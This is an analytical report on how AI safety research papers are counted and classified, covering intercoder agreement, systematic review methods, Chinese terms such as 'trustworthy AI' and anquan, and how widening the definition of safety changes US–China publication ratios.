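Researchers who test keyword lists, classifiers and language models mostly treat human labels as the correct answers. Those labels come from hand coding, in which people read each paper and assign it to a category by following written instructions called a codebook. A codebook for AI safety would contain the definition, examples of papers that do and don't count, and rules for common hard cases. ETO's notes on each phrase of its definition serve much the same purpose.

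Coders usually begin with a practice batch. Suppose two of them read the invented paper on planting a hidden trigger in a traffic-sign classifier. One labels it safety research because it concerns malicious inputs, and the other rejects it because it offers no defence. They discuss the case and add a rule to the codebook, perhaps that research on attacks counts even if it offers no defence. They then label a new set of papers without seeing each other's answers.

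Intercoder agreement is the share of papers that the coders label the same way. Researchers have to calculate it before the coders discuss their disagreements, because afterwards the coders will agree on nearly everything. The coders can then settle their disagreements by talking them through, or a third person can decide.

Labelling every paper twice doubles the work, so some studies have a second person label only a sample, and others use only one coder.

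### From 2,783 papers to 383

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, carried out a systematic review, which is a literature review with a fixed search and written rules for rejecting papers. They searched the titles, abstracts and author keywords in Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research. A paper had to match an AI term, a safety term and at least one term for a stage in a system's life:

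| Group | Search terms |
|---|---|
| AI | machine learning (also supervised, semi-supervised, unsupervised or reinforcement learning), artificial intelligence (also general or super), AI, frontier AI, AGI |
| Safety | `safe*`, `robust*`, `align*` |
| Stage: design | `design`, `develop*`, `architecture`, `model*`, `framework`, `system` |
| Stage: deployment | `deploy*`, `distribut*`, `data*`, `train*`, `fine-tun*` |
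| Stage: operation | `operat*`, `interact*`, `online` |
| Stage: removal | `decomission*`, `remov*`, `eras*`, `delet*` |

The stage terms can't have narrowed the search much, because nearly every machine learning abstract contains "model", "data" or "system". (The misspelt `decomission*` would not match "decommissioning", but for the same reason this hardly matters.)

After removing duplicates, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh had 2,666 papers from the search. They added 117 more by snowball sampling, that is, by following citations outwards from 11 influential papers. This brought in some preprints that the databases don't cover.

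They screened the 2,783 papers first by title and abstract and then by full text. At both stages they rejected a paper if:

- its main focus was not AI or a closely related subfield
- its stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI
- its contribution applied only to one particular application and had no wider lessons for AI safety

That left 383 papers, or 14%. Reading the full text helps in applying the second rule, because abstracts don't always state a paper's motivation. The third rule would probably exclude many papers on how self-driving cars detect pedestrians, so the review is narrower than ETO's count in that respect.

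Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh then coded the 383 papers inductively, developing the categories while reading instead of starting from a fixed list. They added keywords to each paper, merged similar keywords as they went, and ended up with eight types of risk. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, for example classifiers that fail when some training labels are wrong.

They conclude that safety research covers a wide range of practical problems in current systems, and they argue against treating it as mainly about existential risk. The share of the field that such work seems to make up depends partly on the search. A query containing `robust*` will find many papers on noise and outliers. Silva and Oduro would probably have put most of those in their reliability class, and the remaining safety papers would have looked quite different.

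Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that adding their own keywords introduced some bias, but believe the effect was minimal because they coded so many papers. A large sample reduces the effect of random errors, but not of a consistent bias, such as a coder interpreting "safety" broadly in all 383 papers. Their methods section reports no measure of agreement between coders, which would have given some idea of how much the labels depended on who read the papers.

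They ran the final search on 1 November 2023, so the review describes the field before most of its recent growth. In the count of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 91% of the safety papers date from 2024 or later.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search would also be hard to repeat, because the printed query probably leaves out some further limit. Probasco and colleagues' search for terms such as "safety" and "robustness" matched more than 300,000 AI papers, and even a small fraction of those would far exceed Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 2,666.

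### Ethics by conference, safety by laboratory

The same two researchers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, later built a much larger collection of papers to compare AI safety with AI ethics. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), they used a different method to select each field's papers.

For ethics, they took every paper from the proceedings of two conferences, AIES (833 papers) and FAccT (937), from 2018 onwards, except proposals for talks and workshops. They counted all 1,770 papers as ethics papers because of where they appeared, so nobody had to judge each paper's topic.

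They couldn't do the same for safety because it had no peer-reviewed conference of its own. They started with the 383 papers from their review and added 1,397 from 35 organisations and some individual researchers. They chose most of these organisations and researchers because earlier surveys had cited them. The organisations include Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. They applied the review's exclusion rules again to these papers, rejecting, for instance, work on safe AI for electrical grids. The final set of 1,780 safety papers runs to 9 July 2025.

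Many of the safety papers are therefore in the collection partly because of who wrote them. A robustness paper from a university that isn't on the list could enter only through the older review, the chosen individual researchers, or the NeurIPS ML Safety papers from 2022 to 2024, which the list also covers. The only Chinese organisations on the list are two groups at Tsinghua University, so the collection would be a poor basis for comparing countries, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh didn't build it for that purpose.

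The conference rule also has odd effects. It counts AIES and FAccT papers as ethics papers, including some about jailbreaking or data poisoning, but leaves out fairness papers published at NeurIPS.

The main hand coding came after this selection and classified each paper by topic. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used software to explore the two sets, then worked together over three rounds to refine a list of 116 kinds of risk and 149 kinds of remedy. One of them then assigned each of the 3,550 papers up to three of these detailed categories. Because the list already existed, this was deductive coding, the opposite of the method in their review.

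The coder labelled each paper twice, first using only the categories for the paper's own field and then using the full list. The second round showed that the fields overlap on subjects such as interpretability and unreliable benchmarks, where the coder often gave safety categories to ethics papers and vice versa.

The coder saw only titles and abstracts, in random order, and the categories appeared in a different order each time. These are sensible precautions against fatigue and the habit of choosing whatever is at the top of the list. But agreement can't be measured with only one coder, and with 265 categories to choose from, another reader would surely have differed on many papers.

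### Concordia AI's monthly counts

Concordia AI relies on specialists' judgement to select papers and sort them. For its spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, it collected preprints and papers released between April 2023 and May 2024 that were relevant to frontier AI safety and had a "substantial contribution" from Chinese authors. Someone has to decide whether a paper's subject is relevant, its model is at the frontier and the Chinese contribution is substantial. ETO doesn't have to judge how much authors contributed, because it counts a paper towards a country if it has one affiliation there.

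The 2024 report found an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months, up from 6 a month over the seven months before that. That comes to about 130 papers in total, few enough for a small team to read closely.

Concordia also identified the main research groups by looking at the last two or three authors on each paper, who in machine learning are often the senior researchers guiding the work. A group qualified if one of its members was among those authors on at least three of the papers. Eleven groups qualified in 2024, down from 13 in Concordia's October 2023 report, even though the monthly number of papers had more than doubled. Concordia attributes the fall to a much stricter threshold.

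The newest edition came out in July 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. EconoTimes reports that the edition counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. It also counted 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one paper in ten.

Fifty-seven papers is nearly four times the monthly average from early 2024, but one month can be unusually busy. The rise from 11 groups to 28 is harder to interpret. If Concordia changed its threshold of three papers, the two numbers aren't comparable, just as the 2023 and 2024 numbers weren't. Even if it kept the threshold, some groups will have qualified simply because Chinese researchers now publish more safety papers.

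### What does 75% agreement mean?

To measure agreement, ETO had other researchers at CSET independently label 256 of the papers its staff had labelled. The two labels matched for 75% of these papers. ETO describes this as a test of how stable its definition is in practice.

Whether 75% agreement is good depends on how often the coders would have agreed by chance. If only 2% of a random sample of AI papers were about safety, two coders who each picked 2% of the papers at random, without reading any, would agree on about 96% of the sample, because both would reject nearly everything.

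Cohen's kappa, which Silva and Oduro used to compare two language models, corrects for this by dividing the coders' improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If both coders label the same share of papers as safety research, then:

chance agreement = (share labelled safety)² + (share labelled not safety)²

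ETO gives no kappa for this test and doesn't report what share of the 256 papers its coders labelled as safety research, so any calculation has to assume a share. If it was half, chance agreement would be 0.5² + 0.5², or 0.50:

kappa = (0.75 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.50

If it was 30%, chance agreement would be 0.3² + 0.7², or 0.58:

kappa = (0.75 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.40

The 30% assumption is probably closer to the truth, since the classifier's published scores imply that staff labelled about 31% of the validation papers as safety research. On a widely used scale, a kappa of 0.40 is at the border between "fair" and "moderate" agreement. Because the sample is fairly small, chance alone could move the 75% agreement rate by about five points either way, which would put kappa between about 0.29 and 0.52 under the 30% assumption.

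The individual labels give a better sense of what this means. With 30% labelled as safety and equal numbers of disagreements in each direction, the 256 papers would divide like this:

| | Second coder: safety | Second coder: not safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: safety | 45 | 32 | 77 |
| First coder: not safety | 32 | 147 | 179 |
| Total | 77 | 179 | 256 |

Each coder would label 77 papers as safety research, but only 45 papers would be on both lists. If one coder labeled a paper safety research, the chance that the other did too would be 58%. Most of their agreement would come from papers that both rejected.

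Two organisations could therefore use ETO's definition, hire careful readers and publish nearly identical counts, but still have rather different lists of papers. Their counts could also differ. If one coder had applied the definition more generously throughout, most of the 64 disagreements would have been papers that only that coder included, and that coder's total would have been much higher.

Roytburg and Miller's two coders agreed far more often, on 111 of 120 papers (92.5%). Their definition may be clearer than ETO's, but agreement also depends on which papers the coders see. ETO chose papers that might concern safety, so its sample probably contained many borderline cases.

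### Testing a model on labels that people dispute

If every paper had one correct label, one coder would be wrong in every disagreement between two coders. Two coders who disagreed on 25% of papers would then have an average error rate of at least 12.5%, and a higher one if they sometimes made the same mistake, because shared mistakes don't show up as disagreements. For example, two coders who each mislabel 15% of papers at random would agree about 75% of the time, as ETO's coders did.

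Now suppose that one of these coders labels 1,000 papers, of which 300 are really about safety, and a researcher uses the labels to test a perfect classifier. The coder correctly labels 255 of the 300 safety papers and wrongly labels 105 of the other 700 as safety research. The perfect classifier flags all 300 and nothing else. Measured against the coder's labels:

- **Precision:** 255 ÷ 300 = 85%
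- **Recall:** 255 ÷ 360 = 71%
- **Accuracy:** 850 ÷ 1,000 = 85%

The test shows 150 mistakes, although the classifier made none. The coder also counted 360 papers instead of 300, because more papers could be wrongly included than could be missed.

ETO's real classifier scored about as well as this imaginary one. Its published precision and recall imply that its labels matched the staff's for about 85% of the validation papers, which is more often than other CSET researchers' labels did.

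The two figures don't show that the model is better than people at recognising safety research. They come from different samples, and the double-labelled papers may have been harder to label. More importantly, ETO's developers wrote and selected the rules that trained the model by checking them against the staff's labels. If the staff tended to include papers on attacks that offer no defence, the model could have learned to include them too. Those choices would count as correct in the test, because the same staff labelled the test papers.

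Random errors in training labels do less harm than consistent ones. If coders occasionally mislabel a paper through carelessness, the errors can mostly cancel out when a model is trained on enough papers. But the model learns a consistent bias as if it were part of the definition.

Many of the 64 disputed papers may have no correct label. If so, a model's "accuracy" measures only how often it agrees with one group's reading of the definition, and raising it from 85% to 95% might not bring the model any closer to how other experts would label the papers.

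A study could deal with this by having two people label every test paper and reporting the model's results separately for the papers they agreed on. The model's errors on those papers are probably real. The study could also give two counts of safety research, one including all the disputed papers and one excluding them all.

### When is hand coding worth the time?

ETO's classifier chooses from roughly 2.25 million AI papers. At one minute per abstract, reading them all would take one person about 37,500 hours, or around 20 years of full-time work. That is too many to code by hand, so researchers first narrow the papers down with a search, a list of conferences or a list of laboratories. Coders can't recover a paper that this first step left out.

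People are most useful when the decision depends on context. They can read an introduction to find out what a method is for, or notice that an "alignment" paper is about medical images. They can also read papers that have no English title or abstract, which ETO's classifier can't process. This helps especially with Chinese papers, because a reader of Chinese can often tell from the rest of the paper whether *anquan* means safety or security. When the meaning is still ambiguous, Concordia translates the Chinese term for AI *anquan* as "AI safety/security".

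Specialists' opinions can affect how they code papers. Someone who worries mainly about loss of control may see a paper on noisy training labels as ordinary machine learning, while an engineer who works on medical devices may see an obvious safety problem. High agreement doesn't rule out this bias, because colleagues who trained together may share it. Both sets of coders in ETO's test worked at CSET or its own project, so agreement with outside researchers could well be lower than 75%.

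Outsiders can check for this if a study publishes its labels. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have released their full annotated set, so a researcher with a different background could label a few hundred of the same papers without seeing the original labels, then calculate how often the two sets agree. The original study didn't measure agreement because it had only one coder.

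## Does Chinese "trustworthy AI" research count as safety research?

Chinese researchers often present work on robustness, explainability, privacy and fairness under a single name, 可信人工智能 (*kexin rengong zhineng*), usually translated as "trustworthy AI". Anyone comparing countries' safety research has to decide how much of this work to count. Some of it is safety research under almost any definition, but some is about cryptography or how easy software is to maintain.

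### What Chinese documents put under the term

The best-known Chinese text on the subject is CAICT and JD Explore Academy's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021). CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. JD Explore Academy is a research lab at the online retailer JD. Their framework has five properties, which Matt Sheehan translated in MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021):

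- reliable and controllable
- transparent and explainable
- data protection
- delineation of responsibility
- diversity and inclusiveness

CAICT and JD recommend wider use of federated learning and differential privacy, data protection methods that ETO's definition of AI safety ordinarily excludes. In the same document, they recommend commercial insurance for AI, which concerns liability, and a cautious approach to research on artificial general intelligence, which is close to frontier safety.

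Other Chinese texts use the word more narrowly. In September 2021, two months after the white paper, the government's expert committee on AI governance issued *新一代人工智能伦理规范*, a set of ethical norms with six basic requirements. One is to ensure that AI is controllable and trustworthy (可控可信). Fairness and privacy are separate requirements, whereas the white paper includes both in trustworthiness. Cheng and Peng (2023), in *Research on the Construction of Trusted AI Standards System*, name only three properties: explainability, non-discrimination and data security.

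Chinese standards work on trustworthy AI is also mixed. China has had a standards working group on AI trustworthiness since 2020. According to SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Trustworthiness Research Working Group*, its output includes a report on ethical risks and specifications for assessing deep learning algorithms and testing machine learning models. The report would probably fail ETO's test of direct relevance, but the specifications might pass.

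CAICT has changed how it classifies trustworthiness and safety. In 2021 it treated trustworthiness as the broader category, which included safety. Its *Artificial Intelligence White Paper* (2022) covers governance initiatives on trustworthiness and safety as two separate areas. By 2026 CAICT had placed trustworthiness under safety. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a testing programme with five categories of *anquan* (safety or security), one of which includes a test of the trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models.

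CAICT's work on frontier risks also carries the *anquan* label. In February 2026 it released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, which Concordia AI describes in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, as the most comprehensive overhaul so far. The new version adds tests for deception, loss of control, model self-awareness and misuse in dangerous domains. Anyone who searched only for "trustworthy AI" could easily miss this work.

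### The umbrella outside China

Organizations outside China describe trustworthy AI in similar terms. Sheehan noticed that the white paper's five properties match a framework from the consulting firm Deloitte almost exactly and align closely with the OECD's definition. The European Union published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019, and the American standards agency, NIST, published its own list in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023).

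The table below compares the three. The EU column uses the guidelines' four principles and sorts individual properties under them mostly as Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) did in *Quality Attributes and Practices of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a review from Nanjing University.

| Subject | CAICT and JD, 2021 | EU guidelines, 2019 | NIST, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working properly, even under attack | Reliable and controllable | Prevention of harm | Valid and reliable; secure and resilient |
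| Harm to people | No separate heading | Prevention of harm | Safe |
| Human control | Reliable and controllable | Respect for human autonomy | No separate heading |
| Explanation | Transparent and explainable | Explicability | Explainable and interpretable |
| Privacy | Data protection | Prevention of harm | Privacy-enhanced |
| Fairness | Diversity and inclusiveness | Fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
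| Responsibility | Delineation of responsibility | Prevention of harm | Accountable and transparent |

All three cover privacy and fairness. The main difference is that NIST gives safety its own heading and puts security under another. ISO (2020), the international standards organisation, also lists safety, security and privacy separately in its report on AI trustworthiness.

It would therefore be unfair to count all trustworthy AI research for China but only "AI safety" research for the United States. American researchers also work on differential privacy and fair lending models, both of which NIST would class as trustworthy AI. Conversely, a study that dismissed Chinese papers as merely trustworthy AI but accepted American papers on the same problems would understate China's output.

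### One word for safety and security

*Anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security". English-speaking researchers often treat AI safety and AI security as separate fields, so anyone who translates 人工智能安全 has to pick one. A study may then classify a paper by the translator's choice.

The choice between "safety" and "security" can be arbitrary, as official translations show. In June 2019 the expert committee on AI governance issued *新一代人工智能治理原则*, eight principles that aim to make AI 安全可靠可控. The English text from the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) renders this as "safety, reliability and controllability". The 2021 white paper quotes a 2018 speech to the Politburo in which Xi Jinping used the same three terms, and CSET's translation of the paper renders them as "security, reliability, and controllability".

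Translators sometimes render *anquan* as both "safety" and "security" in one title. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* translates a national standard whose full English title begins with "Cybersecurity Technology", and the Chinese title uses *anquan* in both places. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, often writes "safety/security" instead of choosing one.

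Even a single organisation can use 人工智能安全 to mean both "AI safety" and "AI security". Tsinghua AIR, an AI institute at Tsinghua University, published a page on the 2023 International Dialogue on AI Safety, at which scientists warned of unacceptable risks from uncontrolled frontier AI. The page calls the event the 人工智能安全 dialogue and, in its list of signatories, describes the computer scientist Dawn Song as the most cited scholar in 人工智能安全 and privacy. Song is known for work on computer security, so an English translator would probably write "AI safety" the first time and "AI security" the second.

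Chinese writers can be more specific by adding another word. 网络安全 means cybersecurity, 数据安全 means data security, and 功能安全 means functional safety, the engineering of systems so that malfunctions don't hurt people. CICC's *Technical requirements for functional safety of complex intelligent systems* (2025), a standard issued by a Chinese professional society, uses the last of these. But 人工智能安全 on its own remains ambiguous. (Japanese writes "safety" with the same two characters. Japan's guidelines for AI businesses, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *人間とAIの健全な協働に向けて* summarises, list it separately from セキュリティ, the English word "security" in Japanese script.)

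*Anquan* is the hardest case, but the other common terms can also disappear in an English search:

| Chinese term | Possible English renderings | What a search for the exact phrase "AI safety" would catch |
|---|---|---|
| 安全 (*anquan*) | safety, security, safety/security | Papers whose translator chose "AI safety", but none that have only "AI security" |
| 可信 (*kexin*) | trustworthy, trusted, credible | Nothing, unless "AI safety" also appears |
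| 可控 (*kekong*) | controllable, under control | Nothing, unless "AI safety" also appears |
| 可靠 (*kekao*) | reliable, dependable | Nothing, unless "AI safety" also appears |
| 对齐 (*duiqi*) | alignment, aligned | Nothing, unless "AI safety" also appears |

Adding "trustworthy AI" to the query helps, but Cheng and Peng's English title uses "Trusted AI" instead. Adding "alignment" would catch a paper on what CAICT calls 价值对齐失效, which ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* translates as "value alignment lapses".

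Less common translations are harder to anticipate. *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices* (Wang, 2023), a CAICT presentation, reports that the company RealAI unlocked 19 mobile phones with "confrontation" glasses. The Chinese was almost certainly 对抗, the standard word for "adversarial". This is a textbook adversarial attack on face recognition, but a search for "adversarial" would not find that description.

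A classifier or language model that reads the whole abstract depends less on any single word. If the abstract describes fooling a face recognition system, the word "confrontation" has little effect on how the paper is classified. The risk of misclassification is greatest for papers with short abstracts or only an English title.

### What do Chinese bibliometric studies count?

Chinese bibliometric studies usually take their papers from China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the large database of Chinese journals. Many use CiteSpace, a program that maps which keywords and references tend to appear together. Published counts of 可信人工智能 ("trustworthy AI") papers in CNKI are hard to find, and the closest studies cover related subjects.

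*Visual Analysis on Research Progress of Smart Safety Based on Citespace* uses *anquan* as its search subject and covers 148 papers on 智慧安全, or "smart safety", from leading Chinese journals between 2003 and 2023. The main themes are smart cities, smart mines, information security, public safety and smart supervision. Most of these papers probably use sensors or AI to make something else safer, as half the English papers containing "safety" did in Probasco and colleagues' sample. ETO's definition would exclude such papers.

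The studies of AI itself cover more than safety. *基于CiteSpace的国内生成式人工智能研究可视化分析* (2025) analyses 486 CNKI papers on generative AI, also from leading journals. It sorts their subjects into basic technology, practical uses and the governance of risks. The main topics include data security, "agile governance", large models and higher education. Because the 486 papers cover generative AI in general, the figure can't be used as a count of Chinese safety papers, but the risk-governance group would be a sensible place to look for some.

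*Research progress in AI ethics risk based on citespace* draws on papers from 2014 to 2024 in both CNKI and Web of Science. It finds that Chinese research on the ethical risks of AI concentrates on education, ethical risk and governance, while research elsewhere pays more attention to medical ethics, mental health and applications. But the two sets of papers come from databases that cover different journals, which may explain part of the contrast.

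Another study, *Artificial Intelligence and Public Governance*, divides its literature into papers on using AI to govern and papers on governing AI. This distinction would help anyone counting safety papers, because a search for 人工智能 (AI) and 治理 (governance) would return both groups, but only the second has much chance of being about AI safety.

Two more titles could mislead an English reader about the subject. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of the Research Status on Generative AI (GenAI) Security Governance*, translate 安全治理 as "security governance", though "safety governance" would be just as literal. Guan (2026), in *Visualization Analysis of Research Hotspots and Evolution Paths of Artificial Intelligence Trust*, maps research on trust in AI. That subject includes whether people trust a system, which is different from whether the system deserves trust. Guan also took the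 papers from Web of Science, so a study written in Chinese doesn't necessarily analyze Chinese-language research.

The CNKI studies lean towards education, ethics and governance. One likely reason is that Chinese machine learning researchers publish much of their technical work in English. That would fit Toner and Acharya's earlier search, which found no safety clusters with Chinese keywords that it hadn't already found with English ones. A count of CNKI papers matching 人工智能安全 would therefore probably include a lot of policy research and miss much of the technical work.

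### A review of 34 reviews

The Nanjing University review by Li, Liu and colleagues gives its search terms in full. It is a tertiary study, meaning that it reviews other reviews. A paper had to match one term from each of three groups:

- **Quality:** `Trustworthy`, `Trustworthiness`, `Quality Attribute`, `QA`, `Reliabl*`, `Transparency`, `Privacy`, `Secur*`, `Safe*`, `Fair*`, `Robust*`, `Account*`
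- **AI:** `AI`, `Artificial Intelligence`, `Machine Learning`, `Deep Learning`
- **Type of paper:** `Review`, `Mapping`, `SLR`, `SMS`

The last two abbreviations stand for kinds of systematic review. A review of privacy methods could match without mentioning trustworthiness at all. (Oddly, `Reliabl*` would match "reliable" but not "reliability", and the list has no term for explainability.)

The search of four databases returned 634 papers. Li, Liu and colleagues kept 30 and found four more by following citations and checking authors' other work. Of the final 34 reviews, 27 were in English and seven in Chinese, and 32% came from researchers in China. The team extracted 21 properties from these reviews. Privacy was the most common, discussed in 17 reviews, followed by security in 13 and explainability in 10. Only six reviews discussed fairness and three discussed robustness.

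These numbers show that privacy can make up a large part of "trustworthy AI" even when reviewers search for a dozen different terms. According to the lists in the review, seven of the 34 reviews dealt only with privacy. Most of the reviews came from outside China, so the numbers shouldn't be taken as the priorities of Chinese researchers.

The figure for robustness is low partly because of vocabulary. Li, Liu and colleagues define 安全性 as a system's ability to resist manipulation and protect its data and models from attack, and they translate it as "security". Under that heading they discuss adversarial examples and poisoned training data, which ETO counts as robustness. When they turned to practical methods, they combined security and robustness because they found the two so hard to separate. An English-speaking researcher who rejected the security papers as cybersecurity would exclude some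 of the clearest safety research in the review.

Harm to people's lives and health appears in the definition of a different property, human agency and oversight. Only two of the 34 reviews discussed that property.

### Which parts would meet a broad definition?

A second survey treats the subject from an engineer's point of view. Li, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*, wrote a guide for people who build AI systems. *Trustworthy AI* covers eight aspects, and ETO's definition would divide them roughly as follows:

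| Aspect | Would ETO count it? |
|---|---|
| Robustness | **Yes** |
| Generalisation | Partly. Coping with unfamiliar data counts, but a general gain in accuracy probably doesn't |
| Explainability | **Yes** |
| Transparency | Probably, if it helps people understand or check a system |
| Reproducibility | Mostly no. Repeating an experiment is good science, but usually has no direct connection to harm |
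| Fairness | **Yes** for reducing bias, no for arguing about what fairness is |
| Privacy preservation | Mostly no |
| Accountability | Partly. Auditing a system probably counts, but assigning legal liability probably doesn't |

These judgements are based on ETO's written rules, and someone else could reasonably decide a few of them differently. For example, Li, Liu and colleagues define reproducibility as getting the same result from the same data and conditions, and a medical system that gave a different diagnosis each time would be a safety problem.

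The Nanjing review would lose more, because six of its 21 properties are general software qualities, such as portability, compatibility and ease of maintenance. A paper on moving an AI system from one computer platform to another counts as trustworthy AI research in this scheme, but hardly anyone would call it safety research.

### Three ways of counting the same papers

The same review provides a small test of how much the treatment of the umbrella matters. Its chapter on methods for making systems more trustworthy cites 277 papers, which Li, Liu and colleagues grouped by the property each method improves:

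| Property | Papers cited | Under ETO's broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 76 | Mostly out |
| Explainability | 62 | In |
| Security and robustness | 59 | Mostly in |
| Fairness | 59 | In |
| Accountability | 15 | Mostly in |
| Human agency and oversight | 7 | Depends on the paper |

The groups add up to 278 because one paper appears in two of them.

Counting everything under the "trustworthy AI" umbrella gives 277 safety papers, leaving out the privacy group gives 201 (27% fewer), and counting only work on frontier models gives none, because the reviews that cite these papers all appeared before April 2022, months before ChatGPT. The papers come from all over the world, and the review's search terms influenced the mix, so the percentages wouldn't apply to Chinese research as a whole. But the choice of what to count clearly matters more than most of the classification errors in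 a good study.

**Counting everything** labelled "trustworthy AI" can be defended under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safety Conception, which includes any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, such as work on protecting people's medical records. But the label is a poor guide to what research aims to do. It includes portability in the Nanjing review and leaves out fairness in the 2021 ethical norms. A search for the label would also miss most of the relevant work. In 2023 CSET observed that trustworthy AI was not yet considered a research area, although explainable AI had become one. CSET's *Who Cares About Trust* explains that most papers address only part of the concept or one application. Researchers who fix a flaw in a face recognition system, for example, have little reason to write "trustworthy AI" in the abstract.

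**Counting only frontier work** suits a reader who wants to know about catastrophic risk, and it is close to what Concordia does. It excludes nearly all the cryptography and software engineering, but it also excludes the RealAI glasses, which exposed a weakness in phones that people were using. The people working on "trustworthy AI" and frontier safety also overlap. Zhou Bowen, who co-wrote the 2021 survey with Li and Qi, now directs Shanghai AI Lab and chairs the AI safety working group at TC260, China's main body for AI safety standards. At the group's first meeting in March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

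It is better to classify papers by the problem they study than by their label. The same research then gets the same classification whether it is called trustworthy AI, AI security or nothing in particular. Under a broad definition of safety research, a defence against poisoned training data counts, but a faster encryption method or a system for monitoring mines doesn't. A study with a narrow definition can use the same approach on the same papers and will count fewer of them.

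ETO already does something fairly close to this. Its *Who cares about trust* describes trustworthy AI as young and poorly defined, and says that ETO built a classifier for the Research Almanac to help track it. This is presumably the classifier behind the Almanac's safety counts, so ETO seems to have used "trustworthy AI" and "AI safety" for much the same research. A paper counts if it resembles papers that met the written definition.

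The approach takes more work and doesn't settle the hard cases. For example, seven of the 76 privacy papers are about adding noise to a trained model or its answers, which helps stop attackers from extracting personal data. Such leaks happen while a system is in use, so there is a stronger case for counting these papers as safety research than the ones on encrypting training data. Including the seven would raise the total from 201 to 208. A study could report such papers separately.

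Chinese terms are still useful for collecting papers to classify. Researchers could search for 可信人工智能 and 人工智能安全 along with particular problems, such as 鲁棒性 (robustness), 可解释性 (explainability) and 价值对齐 (value alignment). Someone who reads Chinese should then classify the ambiguous papers from the original text.

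## How do privacy, fairness and cybersecurity papers change each country's count?

In ETO's count for 2019 to 2024, the United States has 1.75 times as many AI safety papers as China. But China has published more papers than the United States on several related subjects, including data privacy and attacks on AI systems. A study that counts those subjects as AI safety will probably find a smaller American lead, and possibly none.

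### The Almanac's figures by topic

ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* lists eleven new topics for the dashboard. Four border on AI safety: adversarial machine learning (attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them), AI + information privacy, AI + cybersecurity and AI + cyber defence. The figures below cover English-language papers from 2019 to 2024 and use the same rule for assigning papers to countries. "Top-cited" papers are the 10% of each year's papers on a topic that have the most citations.

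| Topic | US papers (world share) | Chinese papers (world share) | US growth | Chinese growth | US top-cited | Chinese top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 11,829 (21%) | 6,772 (12%) | 66% | 365% | 1,643 | 916 |
| Adversarial machine learning | 6,064 (18%) | 8,984 (27%) | −9% | 105% | 854 | 1,084 |
| AI + information privacy | 1,255 (17%) | 1,781 (23%) | 183% | 504% | 185 | 260 |
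| AI + cybersecurity | 9,444 (17%) | 10,367 (19%) | 118% | 332% | 1,332 | 1,351 |
| AI + cyber defence | 2,370 (13%) | 2,852 (15%) | 161% | 296% | 300 | 389 |

The United States leads only in the first row, both in all papers and in top-cited ones. Chinese output grew faster in every row.

The shares imply about 55,000 papers worldwide on AI and cybersecurity, nearly as many as on AI safety, but fewer than 8,000 on AI and privacy. Adding cybersecurity papers to a safety count could therefore almost double it, while adding privacy papers would change it much less.

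### Adding one topic at a time

If a study widened its definition of safety to include one more topic, each country's new count would be:

combined count = safety papers + papers on the added topic − papers with both labels

ETO's topic pages give the number of papers under each label but not the number with both. If no paper had both labels, adding privacy papers to the AI safety count would give the United States 11,829 + 1,255 = 13,084 papers and China 6,772 + 1,781 = 8,553. The ratio of US to Chinese papers would fall from 1.75 to 1.53. Adding cybersecurity papers instead would lower it to 1.24.

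Some papers surely have both labels, so the table also shows the lowest and highest ratios that the published totals allow. The ratio is lowest if the American papers on the added topic overlap with safety as much as possible and the Chinese ones don't overlap at all, and highest if the reverse is true.

| Topic added to AI safety | US–China ratio with no overlap | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
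|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.75 | – | – |
| Information privacy | 1.53 | 1.38 | 1.93 |
| Cyber defence | 1.48 | 1.23 | 2.10 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.24 | 0.69 | 2.05 |
| Adversarial machine learning | 1.14 | 0.75 | 1.99 |

Adding privacy or cyber defence papers alone could not put China ahead, no matter how many of them already counted as safety research in each country. Adding adversarial machine learning or cybersecurity papers could, but only if the share already counted differed a lot between the two countries. If that share were the same in both, the ratio would be between 1.14 and 1.48 after adding adversarial machine learning papers, and between 1.24 and 1.46 after adding cybersecurity papers.

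Adding up the safety, adversarial, privacy and cybersecurity rows would count many papers two or three times. The resulting totals would be almost equal, at 28,592 for the United States and 27,904 for China.

The ratio for top-cited papers changes much as it does for the full set. If the fields share no papers, adding privacy lowers the ratio from 1.79 to 1.55, and adding cybersecurity lowers it to 1.31. These figures are rougher than those for the full set, because a paper in the most-cited tenth of privacy research might not be in the most-cited tenth of a combined field.

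### What about 2024 alone?

By 2024, China was closer to the United States than the six-year totals suggest. Between 2019 and 2024, American output grew by 66% and Chinese output by 365%. If each country's output grew at its own constant rate, that is about 11% a year for the United States and 36% for China. Combined with the totals, these rates give a rough estimate for 2024 of about 2,500 American safety papers and 2,130 Chinese ones, a ratio of 1.18.

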